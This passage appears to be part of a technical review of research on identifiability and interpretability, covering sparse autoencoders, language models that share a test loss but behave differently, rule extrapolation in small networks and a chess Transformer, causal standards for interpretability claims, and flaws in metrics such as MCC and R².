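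The paper also describes two kinds of content that a sum of concept vectors handles badly. One is which features belong to which object, known as the binding problem. Adding the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A network could have a separate direction for "blue triangle", and the recovery condition would allow many such additions, since it depends only logarithmically on the number of concepts, N. But then the vector for a blue triangle would no longer be the sum of "blue" and "triangle", as Smolensky's definition requires.

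The other is curved features, such as an object's pose. A rotation of 359° is almost the same as one of 1°, but on a straight line the two would be far apart. A network can avoid this by arranging the angles in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions, so no single direction represents the angle. The preprint notes that compressed sensing extends to some curved sets, but that a linear description of them may hold only approximately.

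### Tests with known concepts

Researchers can test recovery directly if they choose the concepts themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The compressed-sensing bound for these numbers is about 101 dimensions, so the task is right at the limit. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, while three other designs found almost none, although they reconstructed the data fairly well. When some concepts were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%. Almost all the concepts they found were among the most common.

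A theorem by Peng and colleagues predicts this pattern. Under their assumptions, an SAE that is too small for all the concepts recovers the most common ones first, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. This is higher than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary, which would mostly hold common concepts, and matched only decoder directions. When they instead matched features by when they were active, 60–66% persisted. Together, these results suggest that SAEs can find common concepts fairly reliably but miss most rare ones.

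Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that SAEs with more powerful encoders can reconstruct better without learning the true concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, their benchmark with known concepts, SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder, which picks features one after another, improved their reconstruction by exploiting interference between concepts.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), with Reizinger as last author, tests SAEs on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It uses sentences generated from a grammar, with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Most features responded to only one of these four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them. By the paper's measures, the SAEs achieved linear recovery but not recovery up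 to permutation, which sparse coding was meant to add. Probes trained with labels usually located the concepts better.

They then changed the model's activations by setting the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum, and measured the effect on all the concepts. For ReLU SAEs on Pythia, the intended effect was on average about 0.3 times the sum of the effects on the other three concepts. TopK did better, at 0.84 when the concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data. When the researchers changed two features at once, the effects added up, so the side effects came from each feature by itself. The test is narrow because it covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, but that should also make it easy.

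## What do low test loss and readable features fail to prove?

Good reconstruction did not show that a sparse autoencoder had found the true concepts. In five papers from 2024 to 2026, Reizinger and his coauthors examine similar gaps between what researchers measure and what they conclude. The papers cover language models, a chess-playing network, interpretability experiments and the scores that researchers use to check identifiability.

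### Language models with equal loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence x gives q(x), the probability of the whole sequence. The test loss is the average of −log q(x) over sequences from the data distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that even a perfect test loss leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined.

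Suppose every training string comes from the language aⁿbⁿ, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aabb. No string in this language starts with ba. The network still computes a distribution for what follows ba, but that distribution doesn't affect the loss, even with infinite data. Two models can therefore both have the lowest possible loss and complete ba differently.

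To demonstrate this, the researchers trained small Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on aⁿbⁿ. They then prompted the models with eight-letter sequences that no string in the language starts with, and checked whether the completed strings had as many a's as b's. Across 20 training runs, the counts matched 43.7% of the time on average, ranging from 34% to 63% per run. Models with extra training towards unequal counts scored 0%, and models with extra training towards equal counts scored 83%. The three validation losses were close, at 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199. You therefore can't infer this behaviour from the loss, though the 0% and 83% scores took deliberate training to produce. The spread among the 20 ordinary runs better indicates how much models vary in practice.

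Few prompts have zero probability in a large collection of web text, so Reizinger and his coauthors also consider very rare prompts, using the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues had proved in 2022 that, for text from a certain family of hidden Markov models, a perfect model learns in context once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and his coauthors change that model only on prompts of this form, shifting probability from the most likely answer to the second most likely until the second is slightly more likely. This raises the loss by at most about log 2 times the probability of such prompts. That probability shrinks at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of examples and c is some constant below 1. With c = 0.5 and 20 examples, the loss rises by less than 0.000001, yet the model now gets these prompts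 wrong. There is no reason to think that ordinary training would find such a model, but the construction shows that low loss alone can't fully explain in-context learning.

The last case study shows that two models can compute exactly the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning because their weights differ. For example, a model that outputs w₁w₂x gives the same outputs with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). But a small gradient step changes the product w₁w₂ in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model starts learning a new task about 50 times faster. The paper also cites an experiment on real networks by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Ordinary training of the larger network led to a different solution with the same loss, but the two solutions differed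 by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

The researchers call for work on three things the loss doesn't capture: how models generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, how well they can be fine-tuned (which also matters for preventing harmful fine-tuning), and the inductive biases behind both. They suggest that identifiability theory should address whether the data determine a particular property, such as in-context learning, rather than the whole distribution. They also ask how many adversarial examples it would take to suppress in-context learning, and whether it would return in a second model that learns to imitate the first.

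### Keeping one rule when another is broken

The position paper tested only Transformers on one language. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), with Reizinger as joint senior author, compared five architectures on six languages, each defined by two rules. For aⁿbⁿ, the rules are that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that the a's come first. The prompt bbaab already breaks the second rule, but adding one more a still makes the counts equal. A model that does this has extrapolated the first rule.

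The table shows the percentage of completions that obeyed the rule they could still satisfy. LSTM and xLSTM are recurrent networks, and Mamba is a state-space model. The fifth architecture, a linear model, did not learn the languages at all.

| Language (rule tested) | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's (even number of a's) | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
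| b's, then an even number of a's (even number of a's) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| aⁿbⁿ (equal counts) | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses (brackets nest and pair up) | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ (equal counts) | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Brackets and parentheses, not necessarily nested (brackets pair up) | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

These figures are averages over five runs, and they are probably too high, because the researchers selected the highest accuracies and counted only completions that the model ended on its own. The earlier 43.7% for aⁿbⁿ is also closer to chance than the position paper suggested. The paper gave chance as zero, based on untrained networks, but a model that picks tokens at random gets 15%.

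The Transformer did best on three of the six languages and worst on the two that require telling odd from even, a known weakness of the architecture. On the second language in the table, it followed the even-number rule on only 16% of prompts from the training distribution, while the LSTM followed it on 100%, although their test losses were similar (0.039 for the Transformer and 0.037 for the LSTM). This is probably because parity only affects where a string may end, which is a small part of the loss. So a model with low test loss can still break a rule of the language, even on prompts like those it was trained on.

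To explain why models extrapolate rules, Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal learner based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. It considers every computable explanation of the training data and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each explanation also includes predictions for prompts that never occur. If two explanations fit the training data equally well and differ only on such prompts, more data doesn't change their relative weights. An explanation whose shortest program is ten bits shorter therefore keeps 1,024 times the weight of the other. As a result, the learner completes these prompts mostly according to the simplest explanations.

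There is some evidence that real networks also favour simplicity. The Transformer first learned to put a's before b's, which the researchers consider the simpler rule, and only later to match their counts. But K can't be computed, and the researchers argue only informally that the simplest explanations would preserve the unbroken rule. The account also doesn't explain why the architectures differ so much.

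These experiments used tiny models and artificial languages. In a larger follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter Transformer to predict the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. They removed about 2.5 million positions that had arisen through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens, from a set of 528 million. The model's moves were legal in about 97% of positions of the kind removed and in all the ordinary test positions, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

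Strategy carried over less well than the rules. In tournaments against five weakened engines, the model came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. About 96% of its moves in Horde were legal. If errors were independent, it would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only about a fifth of the time. The positions with extra queens are also a milder test than bbaab, because they don't break any rule of chess and a queen moves the same way however many there are.

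### What interpretability experiments can support

If the loss can't settle how a model behaves, researchers can look inside the model instead. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an ICML 2026 position paper that Shruti Joshi led, with Reizinger and Dhanya Sridhar as equal advisers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that such studies often support weaker conclusions than their wording suggests. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

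- *Association:* Researchers find that activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.
- *Intervention:* They replace the activations, and the refusal rate changes. This shows that the change has an effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).
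- *Counterfactual:* They take one prompt that jailbroke the model and ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse. An answer covers only that prompt, unless they also have a causal model that extends it to others.

Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state and try another treatment. But to reach the last rung, counterfactuals, researchers also have to specify what stays fixed while the activations change. The paper leaves open when they can use activation patching, the standard technique for replacing activations, to answer a counterfactual question.

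By this standard, training a sparse autoencoder provides only associational evidence, which doesn't show that its features are unique. If a written label predicts when a feature will be active on new text, that evidence is also associational, and the feature may not affect the model's output. Evidence for a circuit, a set of components that supposedly carries out a task, usually comes from interventions. Suppose either of two components can trigger refusal. Switching on the first makes the model refuse, so it is sufficient, but removing it may change nothing because the second still works. Calling the first component "the refusal circuit" would therefore be a mistake.

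The paper includes a pilot study of how common such wording is. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 186 claims from 50 papers, and about 53% could be read as stronger than the method supported. But the rate was 42% when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, and agreement among seven models on how strong the claims were fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Under the instructions, words such as "encodes" and "represents" also counted as claims on the highest rung, although many authors use them loosely. The researchers warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

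A pragmatist might object that a method that works does not need an identifiability guarantee. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Researchers have obtained useful results without identifiability theorems. For example, they have induced refusal by adding directions called steering vectors to a model's activations.

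Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, so researchers must rule out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail on the goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that researchers can use identifiability theory to work out which assumption to check. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, a method may recover only a blend of the two.

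The reply makes a convincing case for checking whether results carry over, but a less convincing one for needing identifiability theory. A pragmatist can test a method directly on rephrased prompts and new data, and the paper concedes that such tests partly address the problem. The theory's advantage would be predicting failures before anyone observes them, but the paper leaves that to future work. The two sides also disagree less than it first appears, because the paper accepts that the required guarantee depends on the task. Binary classification needs only linear recovery, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating individual factors.

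### When the scores themselves mislead

Researchers usually test identifiability methods on synthetic data, where they know the true factors and can score how well a network recovered them. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues show that the common scores can be badly wrong. The most popular is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which 25 of the 62 papers in their review used. It matches each factor with one coordinate of the representation so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations.

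Take the code (z₁ + 0.5z₂, z₂ + 0.5z₁), where both factors have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The covariance of z₁ with the first coordinate is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of that coordinate is 1.25 + ρ. By symmetry, the second pair gives the same result, so

MCC = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

| Correlation between factors (ρ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

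The code mixes the factors in the same way throughout. The score rises only because the factors become more alike, so any mixture of them correlates strongly with both. A researcher who saw a score of 0.99 would probably conclude that each coordinate had recovered one factor.

The researchers ran all their tests on codes like this one, which they built by hand instead of training a network. They knew exactly how each code related to the factors, so they could attribute a wrong score to the metric rather than to poor training. But these tests can't show how often the scores have misled people about trained networks.

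MCC failed in other ways too. It was perfect for a code that kept only one of ten factors, because it only counts matched pairs. It was too low when a code spread each factor over several coordinates, for instance as sin z and cos z. It fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors were still recoverable. DCI-D, a score that measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, was too high for codes that mixed all the factors linearly. It rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10.

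Even random numbers can get a high MCC, because with many coordinates and few samples, some coordinates will match a factor by chance. Pure noise scored 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples. The researchers therefore call MCC unreliable when there is more than one coordinate per ten samples, and warn that studies of large language models routinely exceed this limit. But their approximation for the score on noise, √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n samples, depends on more than the ratio. With 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, which is well over their limit, it gives only about 0.2. Their advice to report the score of a random code alongside the real one is safer than relying on the ratio.

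R², the share of variance explained, is more reliable. It stayed near zero on noise because the researchers computed it on held-out data. For the mixed code above, it is 1 at every ρ between −1 and 1. This is the correct score for linear recovery, which the cross-entropy theorem guarantees for classifiers.

R² can be misleadingly high when a code leaves out factors that correlate with the ones it keeps. If two factors, z₁ and z₂, have a correlation of 0.9, a code containing only z₁ explains 81% of the variance in z₂, so the average R² is about 0.9 even though z₂ is missing. R² can also be too low when the missing factor is redundant. In the circuit example, a code can leave out voltage without losing information, but R² still fell in tests where the code left out a factor that depended jointly on two others. The preprint is inconsistent about codes with more coordinates than factors, since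 one summary describes R² as robust and another lists it as failing. In the experiments, R² was stable when the extra coordinates were scaled copies of single factors, but collapsed when they were nonlinear combinations of several.
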